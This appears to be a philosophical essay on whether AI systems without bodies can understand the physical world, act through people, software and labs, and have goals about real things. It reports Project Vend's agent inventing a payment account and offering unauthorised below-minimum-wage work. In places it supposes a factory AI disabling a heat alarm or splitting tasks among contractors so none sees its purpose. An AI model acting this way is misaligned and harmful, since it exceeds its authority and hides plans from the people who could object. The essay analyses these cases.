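The choice of probe can affect results more than the choice of model. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the score for V-JEPA 2 rose from 41% with the simplest probe to 78% with one that could follow changes over time. This suggests the model contains more physical information than simple probes detect. But as with the mazes, the model may not use that information, and a powerful probe may compute some of the answer itself.

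*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compares V-JEPA 2 with a similar model trained on video from babies' head-mounted cameras. The baby-camera model had less than 0.01% as much video, yet the two models' scores on IntPhys 2 were 50% and 52%. If watching were enough, we might expect the amount of video to make a larger difference. The baby-camera model saw roughly what a baby saw, but only the baby chose where to go. In that respect, the model resembles the kitten in Held and Hein's 1963 experiment that rode in a gondola while another kitten's walking moved it.

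All the models in this comparison failed, and none had learned by acting, so the comparison can't show what would have helped or whether they need a body. A different way of training on video, a better memory or a few hours of interaction might be enough.

### What language models make of smelling and kicking

People also know what it is like to smell a rose or kick a ball. *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some ratings were of features such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others were of how strongly people experience it through senses such as sight or smell, or which parts of the body they use to act on it.

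The models came closest to people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, did worse on sensory features, and did worst on features related to bodily action. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features, but they differed from the other models in other ways too.

This is some of the clearest evidence that text leaves out part of what people know, and the missing part is roughly what an embodiment critic would expect. But rating how much a word involves the hands is different from planning a task done by hand. A model could rate "wire" oddly and still correctly predict that a wire will snap under too much tension. The improvement with images also suggests that new kinds of input can fill some of the gap without a body.

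### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

The video tests look for physical knowledge directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from what an agent can do. It proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two possible actions. They also assume that the agent is competent, meaning that for any goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. Here *δ* is a permitted failure rate, so an agent with *δ* = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent.

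In the proof, an observer learns what the agent expects by offering it choices. As a simplified example, suppose a machine jams on 20% of starts. The observer gives the agent a goal, which it achieves if it presses a green button and the machine jams at most 10 times in the next 100 starts, or if it presses a red button and the machine jams more than 10 times. A competent agent presses red. The observer raises the threshold to 11 jams, then 12, and so on. Somewhere near 20 the agent should switch to green, and the switching point reveals how often it expects the machine to jam. With enough choices of this kind, an observer can recover the probability of every result of every action without looking inside the agent.

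If the true probability of a result is *P*, the recovered estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For the jamming machine, with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 6 percentage points. If the agent can manage only 11 steps, the limit is about 19 points. The limit is again about 6 points for an agent that pursues goals of 1,001 steps but succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. Even an agent that usually fails at long plans therefore needs an accurate model to succeed as often as it does.

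Rare events are an important exception. If a result happens 1% of the time, the limit on the error with *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 1.5 percentage points, so an agent could treat that result as impossible and still satisfy the assumptions. In a factory, that result could start a fire. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next moment. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

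The assumptions are strict, but the result may still hold when an agent violates some of them. In an artificial environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, drops the requirement that the agent can observe its whole environment.

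Brooks built his robots hoping to get intelligent behaviour without a model of the world, but Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent must learn one to handle many long tasks. They add that general competence in the real world must therefore be at least as hard to achieve as an accurate model of it. This helps the embodiment critic in one respect, because if watching and reading cannot supply such a model, a system that has only watched and read will not be generally competent, however large it is.

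But the proof applies to any agent that meets its conditions, whether or not it has a body and however it was built or trained. Once a system without a body has shown that it can reach many different goals through long sequences of steps, a critic who says it lacks a model has to dispute that competence and can't just point to the missing body.

Neither side can conclude much more than this from the theorem. It guarantees only a model of the environment in which the agent is competent, so if that environment consists of files and web pages, the agent may know nothing about wire. The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses the model to plan, or explain what makes the model *about* the environment.

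An agent can also plan well without fully understanding causes. Suppose a machine's noise and vibration always rise together when the agent speeds it up. The agent can plan without knowing which causes the other, but it would need to know this to predict whether fitting a silencer would stop the vibration. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent must learn such causal relations to adapt to enough changes in its environment. An agent that copes with many goals in one factory might therefore do badly in another with altered machinery.

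### Has the definition already decided the matter?

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They identify four abilities that together satisfy five published definitions of intelligence: having motivation, predicting what comes next, understanding causes and learning from experience. They think prediction can come from statistical patterns alone, without grounding, but that the other three require an environment that responds consistently to what the agent does. That environment need not be physical.

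The argument depends heavily on its list of abilities, which omits physical intuition. Ma and Narayanan consider the objection that physical intuition might require a body. They reply that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, and that an agent living on the internet doesn't need such intuition. This reply follows from their definition of intelligence, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. One of the five definitions they started from mentions achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", and the physical world is a large part of that range. A follower of Dreyfus would also want to add a fifth ability to the list, telling what matters in a situation.

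The argument is not completely circular, because Ma and Narayanan give a reason to doubt that only a creature with a body can learn about causes. An agent that changes a file and sees a program fail is intervening just as much as a child who pushes a toy. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a system may not need to interact with anything during its main training, as long as it can experiment once it is in use.

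Ma and Narayanan cite the original IntPhys test as part of their evidence that a system could learn physical intuition without a body. That evidence now looks weaker, since a model with a nearly perfect score on the test did little better than guessing on the more realistic version. Their claim may still be right, and the rising Physics-IQ scores give it some support, but nobody has yet shown that a system without a body can learn anything close to the range of things an ordinary person knows about the physical world.

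An agent could have all four of Ma and Narayanan's abilities on the internet and still not know why the wire was coming off the spool curved, unless it thought to send a photo to someone who knew.

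## Can an AI without a body act through people, software and laboratories?

A factory owner who can't tell good wire from bad can employ someone who can. An AI system could likewise send an instruction to a person or machine with the skills to carry it out, then receive the result as text or data. If this works well enough, the system can change physical things without any physical skill of its own.

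Suppose the wire in the paperclip factory starts to come off the spool curved, and misshapen clips jam the line. The model and a technician might deal with it like this:

1. The hourly count falls. The model finds no change of supplier or settings in its records, so it asks the technician to look at the machine and tell it what she sees.
2. She notices the curve, bends a piece of wire between her fingers, and decides that the rollers meant to straighten it are too loose. She types this into her phone.
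3. The model looks up the manual, tells her to tighten the rollers by two turns, and moves an urgent order to another machine.
4. She stops after one turn because she can hear the wire starting to drag. She runs a few clips and checks them by hand.
5. The count recovers, and the model moves the order back.

The technician supplies all the physical know-how, at the second and fourth steps. The count showed that something was wrong, but not what. The technician caught the model's mistake, the extra turn, before it did any damage, and the model may never receive any record of it. If the clips had passed the sensor but been too weak to hold paper, nobody would have noticed unless she had tested some.

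The loop reduces Dreyfus's relevance problem without removing it. The model had to recognise that the falling count was worth asking about, but it didn't have to know what to look for, because a vague question can be enough if the person answering knows what matters.

### Acting through people

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of the language model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It was told that it was a digital agent and that people at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, could restock or inspect the shop for it. Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free.

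Claudius lost money, but few of its reported failures had much to do with handling physical objects. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, and did not change course when a customer pointed this out. That last mistake looks like a failure to recognize what matters, but better vision would not have helped, because the customer had told Claudius about the free drinks.

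In one episode, Claudius acted as if it had a body, announcing that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it could not wear clothes or make deliveries in person, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not fully explain what had happened. An AI that forgets it needs people to do physical work is clearly bad at managing them.

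Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The business now rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it expanded to New York and London. Claudius still had to ask a person before buying anything. People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents had difficulties with customers.

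Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, but it was another AI agent built on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. A person also had to stop Claudius when it responded to a report of shoplifting by trying to recruit a member of staff as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to offer. Knowing the law is not a physical skill, so these cases show that people supplied judgement as well as physical work.

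Andon Labs has since let agents hire staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a company card and a shop in San Francisco. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It watches the shop through security cameras. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

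Luna's mistakes included choosing a painter based in Afghanistan for the storefront. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing him only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people reviewed and carried out the decision. The staff sometimes could not act without Luna. When two visitors tried to buy mugs while it was offline, the employee on duty had no authority to take their money.

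An AI agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The agent then suggested using a high-speed oven, and the baristas had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. An embodiment critic could easily have predicted this error. The agent also applied for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

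In all these businesses, Andon Labs had arranged for willing helpers and was ready to step in. A stricter test is whether agents can get strangers to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites AI agents to advertise tasks for people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings, nearly all from that site, and found that 48.5% asked for physical action. The required evidence included a photo in 37.1%, which would give an agent feedback on the work. But only 72 listings came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, under 20 displayed names, and the labels do not show whether a person was directing the account.

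Completed jobs are harder to find. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 listings from the site's first weeks. Of these, 99 arrived through channels meant for software, though a person could use them too. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no record of a worker filling the job. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a reporter's two days on the site. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and, when he hesitated, sent ten messages in 24 hours. So far, there is good evidence that agents can ask strangers for physical work, but only weak evidence that they often get it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions against generalising about such markets until more of them have been studied for longer.

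### Acting through software

Businesses used text to cause physical changes long before language models existed. When a supplier receives a purchase order, which is a few lines of data, it sends a lorry to the factory. A line in a staff schedule determines who works at a machine on Sunday. Neither contains instructions for driving or running a machine, because the people who act on them already know how.

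In an industrial control system, a small computer beside the equipment reads sensors and switches motors, heaters and valves. An operator or another program sends it a target, such as 180 degrees, and the controller reaches and holds that temperature by feedback, as a thermostat does. The engineers who built and tuned the controller had to know how quickly the metal heats up, but an operator or program can send the target without that knowledge.

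*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (DeepMind, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the best ones that met its safety limits. The local control system checked these settings against its own limits before applying them, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%. The system was not a language model and did a narrow task, but it controlled large machines well without a body in Dreyfus's sense.

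Errors are more dangerous on this route in one respect, because a controller carries out any command within its limits, whereas a barista can question a silly order. Safety then depends on whether the engineers set the right limits and whether the AI can change them. In the factory, a typed command could disable the heat alarm. A mechanical switch that cut the power above a certain temperature would still have worked after that command.

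Much of the physical world is also still not connected to software. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, joked at a conference that his company had yet to find a coffee maker that other software could control. The vending machine was the company's best business partly because it was the simplest, while the café and the shop involved baristas, contractors and city officials.

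### Acting through laboratories

An automated laboratory combines these routes. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called Coscientist, which gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, access to web search, equipment manuals and software for running code. The researchers asked it to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules. It looked up suitable conditions, chose among the chemicals provided, calculated the volumes, and wrote a program for a robot that measures out liquids.

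Coscientist used the wrong name for a command to the heating equipment, then found the right one in the manual and corrected its program. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had produced the intended substances. People supplied the chemicals and equipment and moved the sample plates by hand, but made no decisions during the experiment. GPT-4, the model behind Coscientist, caught its own error because it was in text, but could not have noticed a badly seated plate in the same way.

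In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory. The project aimed to make a protein more cheaply by using a mixture of ingredients taken from cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The project tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, and OpenAI reported that the protein cost 40% less to produce than with the previous best method.

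GPT-5 decided which mixtures to try and how to interpret the measurements. People chose the aim and the protein, built the laboratory, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved some of the procedures. Another program rejected any design the robots could not physically carry out. So the project is good evidence that a model can direct a long series of experiments, but not that it could set up such a laboratory or keep it running.

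Dreyfus might have called this laboratory a microworld, because engineers had arranged it so that everything that mattered came back as a measurement. That seems right, but it offers limited reassurance because the robots made real protein, unlike the toy blocks of the 1970s, which existed only inside a program. Companies also have good commercial reasons to turn more of their work into similar microworlds.

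### What people can't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend's face without being able to explain how. Laboratory work depends heavily on this *tacit knowledge*, such as how hard to shake a tube or when a sample looks wrong.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had managed it from written descriptions alone, and that those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In later work he explained that people had some of the crucial knowledge without being aware of it. One electrical lead had to be short, and people who copied the layout of a working laser made it short without realising that this mattered, so a language model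 could not have learned this from their notes.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far advice from a language model can make up for missing laboratory skill. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks relevant to the risk of biological misuse. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

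Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differed by one person, and the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. These results suggest that the models may have helped with single steps but did not enable many beginners to finish the whole job.

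This is some of the best evidence for a limit on acting through others, because the novices had access to instructions and still failed at the physical work. But the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones might give better advice or make more use of photos of the work. The models also only answered questions and didn't direct the work, so a novice who didn't notice a problem might never have asked about it.

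The trial also cannot show what happens with skilled helpers, since it recruited unskilled people. An experienced technician already knows how to handle the samples and may need only a plan. In that case the model does not need the tacit knowledge itself, just as the factory model never learns how wire feels. But the model does have to find someone who has that knowledge, which is difficult for an employer that lacks it. Luna's short phone calls would show how well an applicant talks about a craft, which Polanyi argued is only part of knowing it.

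### Who understands the wire?

Suppose the factory model and its technician keep production going through a year of faults. Together they are clearly skilled at making paperclips. An embodiment critic can say that only the technician is grounded, so the model relies on her competence and has none of its own.

A related dispute arose over Searle's best-known thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Some of Searle's opponents replied that the whole system, including the rules, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and still not understand Chinese. In the factory, the technician does understand wire, so the question is whether her understanding counts as the model's.

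Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a possible standard in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind because he always has it with him and trusts its contents. By this standard, a controller that is always connected and carries out the commands it receives might count as part of the factory system's mind. The technician meets the standard much less well, since she goes home in the evening and has purposes of her own.

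The critic also has to explain why relying on others' skills is different for a machine. The factory's owner may never have straightened a wire either, yet nobody doubts that he wants paperclips, and people often talk sensibly about things that only experts can recognise. The critic can reply that the owner has at least held a paperclip. That is a real difference, but the danger of the factory seems unlikely to depend on it.

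An overheating machine will burn whether the model has the grounding itself or relies on somebody else's skill. But who has the grounding matters a great deal for prevention, because a person who supplies the skill can refuse to use it, as the baristas did with the eggs. To refuse, that person has to see enough of the plan, and Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its purpose. If the model asked one contractor to move a heat sensor for cleaning and another to speed up the machine, neither would have an obvious reason to object.

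Dependence on people also weakens the version of the catastrophe argument in which an AI kills everyone. An AI that still needed technicians would undermine its own goals by killing them, at least until robots and controllers could do their work. This dependence gives the AI a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them refuse.

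## What are the goals of a text-trained system about?

The technician who straightened the wire has handled thousands of paperclips, but the model that instructed her has only read about them. Some internal state makes the model act when the hourly count falls. That state might be about paperclips, or it might only register the word "paperclip" and the words that usually appear near it. The embodiment argument holds only if the state registers nothing more than those words, and if the model's lack of a body is the reason.

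### An octopus and a brain in a vat

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the sceptical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a story about an octopus. Two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never seen a coconut, and nothing it has learned seems to connect the signal for "coconut" to one. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

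Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. But good answers do not settle what the octopus's signals mean, because even an octopus that never made a mistake would have had access only to the signals.

Hilary Putnam's brain in a vat, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), has a much richer inner life, because a computer gives it the experiences of someone walking among trees. Putnam supposed that every thinking creature has always been such a brain and that the machinery arose by accident, so nobody who had seen a tree programmed it. He argued that the brain's word "tree" cannot refer to real trees, because nothing connects the two. At most it refers to trees in the simulation, or to whatever in the computer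 produces them.

The brain in a vat seems to see and touch trees as vividly as anyone, so rich experience is evidently not enough to make words refer to things. This counts against the view that a camera would supply the missing meaning. The factory model has much less going on inside it but, unlike the brain, it learned from text written by people who had bought, bent and lost real paperclips. The octopus likewise listened to people who ate coconuts.

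### Borrowing a word's reference

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers to reject the older view that a name refers to whatever best fits the speaker's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain why using the example of a student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantive belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be referring to anyone.

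Luke differs from the ants in his history. On causal-historical theories, people first use a name for a particular person or thing, others learn the name from them, and later speakers who use it refer to that same person or thing. Putnam added that speakers defer to experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech". If she points to an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, because she is using the word for the tree that experts call a beech.

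Mandelkern and Linzen think language models may inherit reference in the same way. A model's training text consists of words with histories, and those histories matter to what its words refer to even if the model has no access to them, as they do for Luke. Their last example is Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text messages on a screen. If he learned to write fluently, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. Izzy has about as little contact with physical things as Putnam's brain, but the messages he reads come from real speakers.

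This doesn't quite answer Bender and Koller, who asked whether a model could *learn* what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words do refer. A person can refer to someone without being able to identify him, as Luke referred to Peano but could not have picked him out of a line of mathematicians.

### Does borrowing need an intention?

Luke clearly belongs to a community of speakers, but it is less clear that a language model does. Perhaps a member has to draw the usual inferences, such as that a beech is a tree. A model should be able to do this, because connections between words are what it learns best. A more serious worry is that a speaker has to *intend* to refer to something.

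If referring requires an intention, Mandelkern and Linzen think it is more plausibly that Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever it refers to in his community than to whoever fits his beliefs, since the latter would have made him refer to Gödel. The intention can at most be implicit, because small children refer to things successfully without ever thinking this explicitly. A critic could still argue that a model lacks even an implicit intention, because intending requires consciousness, a representation of oneself, or goals of one's own. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, and warn against asking more of models than of children.

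In the factory case, requiring goals makes the appeal to deference circular. If the model can refer to paperclips only by intending to, and can intend only if it already has goals, then deference cannot explain how its goals came to be about anything, because the intention to defer must already have content.

Even if the model's words refer to things, that doesn't give the model a goal. A shop's till prints "paperclips" on a receipt, and the word refers to paperclips, but the till has no goal involving them. Mandelkern and Linzen limit their claim to words and do not try to settle whether the model itself refers. *Teleosemantics* (2016) makes a related point with the sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris". The sentence has its meaning because English speakers understand it in a certain way, but this leaves unexplained what gives the speakers' own mental states their content.

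### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics tries to answer that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that the content of a mental state depends at least partly on functions, and they usually explain a thing's function by what evolution or a similar process selected it for. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. A diseased heart still has that function, even if it can no longer perform it. In the same way, a state whose function is to indicate a cat can occur when crumpled paper blows down the street.

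In the usual example, a small, dark, moving thing triggers a state in a frog's visual system, and the frog snaps at the thing. In a pond it is normally a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. If the state were about whatever triggers it, it would be about both flies and pellets, and the frog could never be mistaken.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, what the state is about depends on the systems that use it. Snapping and swallowing helped earlier frogs only when they caught food, so the state is about frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. In Karen Neander's theory, it depends on the system that produces the state. Evolution selected that system for responding to small, dark, moving things, so the state is about those. The pellet is one of them, so the frog has seen correctly and is just unlucky that the pellet isn't food.

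Fred Dretske's account of action also requires learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to peck at red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Pecking in that state brings a reward, so the bird learns to do it, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets and the pecking is an action. The frog's snap would not count as an action because it is inborn.

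None of these accounts requires the animal to understand what its states are about. They might also apply to a trained network, since learning can partly substitute for evolution.

### What has training selected?

When a model is trained only to predict the next word, training preserves the internal states that help with prediction. Mollo and Millière call next-word prediction the model's *proximate function* and accept that this function concerns only language.

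They suggest, more tentatively, that prediction can sometimes give a model functions that involve things beyond the text. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed internal states that track the position on the board. A state that tracks the number of paperclips in stock could likewise help a model predict a factory's log. But that state would help just as much if a novelist had invented the log. Next-word training rewards a model for predicting what people write about paperclips, real or imaginary, so it seems doubtful that the training selects any state because it tracks real ones. This is hardly a problem in Othello, because the list of moves determines what is on the board.

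Mollo and Millière's main argument is about later training, in which people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. Developers then train the model to give answers that this network predicts people will rank highly. As a result, the model's internal states that lead to true answers persist because of how things are in the world. The model still depends on people for its connection to the world, but nearly everyone who talks about enriched uranium also depends on other people for their connection to it.

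Rankings test truth less directly than this suggests. Many people believe that the Norwegian Johan Vaaler invented the paperclip, although the familiar design was probably already on sale in Britain. If the rankers believe it too, training will reward the model for repeating it. Training therefore selects for answers that people believe are true. On subjects people know well, these answers usually are true, which may be enough for a theory of content, since evolution also worked with imperfect signs of food.

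Having a body hardly matters on this account. Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the recordings. The network would have far more information about the physical world than a language model does, but it would still only predict records. Connecting a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states are about either, if nobody trains the model on whether the robot succeeds. In a later post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that some newer robot systems learn from images, bodily states and actions together, so training preserves certain internal states because they help the system choose successful actions.

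### Replies from 2026

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces any grounding a model has to the relations between words. People's use of words for real things leaves patterns in language, and training may turn these into stable numerical relations inside the model. An experiment that Mollo and Millière describe provides some evidence of such structure. Researchers showed GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical codes, and it gave fairly accurate codes for other colour words. But structure alone doesn't determine what it represents, because the same structure can fit many different things. Four states arranged in a ring could stand for the points of the compass or for the four seasons, and something besides the ring has to determine which. The history of how people used the words could do this, so *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* has a stronger case when it appeals to human practice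 than it would from the numbers alone.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Mollo and Millière that the only relevant kind of grounding is a link to things in the world, but thinks the problem is unsolved.

Two commenters on Mollo and Millière's post doubted the whole approach. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer's reading varies with temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing, and that a more complicated causal chain would not change this. His objection only partly applies, because Mollo and Millière claim that some of the model's states have content, not that the model understands them. Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it works.

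I find Kryszak's question harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a theory of where content first comes from would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on somebody's intentions. If a controller's settings have a function only because an engineer chose them for a purpose, any content they have comes from the engineer. By contrast, a network's developers choose what to reward, but training keeps whatever raised the reward, including states that nobody planned and that the developers might have rejected. A teleosemanticist can therefore argue that the selection was blind, even though people set it up.

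### From having content to having a goal

Rewards for true answers could at most give the model something like beliefs about paperclips. A belief should fit the world, whereas a goal is achieved when the world changes to fit it. Mollo and Millière mention this difference but leave the content of goals for further work. Butlin asks the related question of what kind of training gives a system goals at all.

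His answer is training that takes account of an action's consequences. In supervised learning, the system receives the correct output for each input, and its output does not affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situations it faces later. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

Suppose a dirty machine makes 60 paperclips an hour and a clean one makes 150, but cleaning takes an hour. A system has two hours and gets one point per paperclip. It uses Q-learning, a common method, to estimate the total reward that will follow from each action. In a simplified form, it replaces its estimate after every action with

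reward just received + estimated value of the best next action.

All the estimates start at zero. After some practice, the system's estimate for running the dirty machine in the first hour is 60 + 60 = 120. The first time it tries cleaning, it gets no paperclips and its estimate for the next hour is still zero, so the estimate for cleaning stays at zero. Then it runs the clean machine for an hour, and its estimate for doing that rises to 150. The next time it cleans, the estimate for cleaning becomes 0 + 150 = 150, which is more than 120, so from then on it cleans first.

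On Butlin's account, the system now cleans *because* cleaning leads to more reward later, which gives it a goal in a minimal sense. It keeps the goal even if its developers stop the training, because the training still explains what it does. He denied that a plain next-word predictor has goals, because the words it produced during training didn't become part of its later inputs, as they do when it writes a long passage. Developers have since trained many language models with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and these come much closer to meeting his conditions.

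Butlin's paper leaves open whether such a system aims at paperclips or at the number on the counter, because it is not about content. It also does not deal directly with the factory model, whose goal came from a typed instruction rather than from training on paperclips. Millikan's example of the chameleon may help here. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the chameleon is sitting on, so a particular pattern can have the function of matching a particular background even if no chameleon has sat there before. Similarly, if training selected a mechanism for carrying out instructions, the state that mechanism forms in response to "make more paperclips" has the function of bringing about more paperclips. This condition may well not hold, because training might instead have selected a mechanism for producing replies that people like.

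### One state under seven accounts

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the factory model and call it K. K grows stronger when the model's input implies there will be more paperclips, and it makes the model favour commands that fit that outcome. The table shows what K would be about if the model had learned only to predict words, and if developers had afterwards rewarded it for either true answers or the factory's output. The last column is for an exact copy of the model that came about by chance.

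| Account | Next-word training only | Then rewards for true answers | Then rewards for output | Chance copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Words only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Causal history and deference | The model's word may refer to paperclips; K unsettled | Same | Same | No reference at first |
| Millikan | What people would write | Paperclips, if answers succeed by being true | More paperclips, if the rewards depended on them | Nothing |
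| Neander | Patterns in text | Patterns in text, or the paperclips behind them | Signs of output, or output itself | Nothing |
| Dretske | Patterns in text | Paperclips, if K survived because it tracked them | Same | Nothing until it learns |
| Mollo and Millière | Doubtful outside narrow areas such as games | Paperclips | Probably paperclips | Nothing |
| Butlin (does the model have a goal?) | No | Possibly | Yes | Not at first |

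Millikan, Neander and Dretske developed their theories mainly for people and animals, so their rows involve some guesswork. Dretske would probably have rejected his row because, according to Butlin, he thought genuine intelligence has to come from learning and so could not be artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske knew that neural networks learn.

The verdict on K often changes with the model's training, but in every row it is the same whether or not the model has a body. This is a serious problem for the embodiment argument's second step, that grounding requires a body. A critic can still reject all these theories, as Stegemann does, or argue that the model falls short for some other reason. But the critic would then need an account of content that makes a body necessary, and Putnam's brain suggests that even if a body were necessary, bodily experience would not be enough.

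### A copy with no history

The last column of the table comes from a thought experiment in Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by chance turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. This *swampman* walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. But its states have no history of selection, so on a teleosemantic theory they aren't about anything. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that these theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on the past.

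A faulty memory chip could in principle likewise produce a copy of the factory model by chance, if it filled up with random numbers that happened to match the model's own. (An ordinary copy of the file would inherit the original's history.) The chance copy would order the same wire and disable the same heat alarm without that history. So if content depends on history, a system without content isn't necessarily safe.

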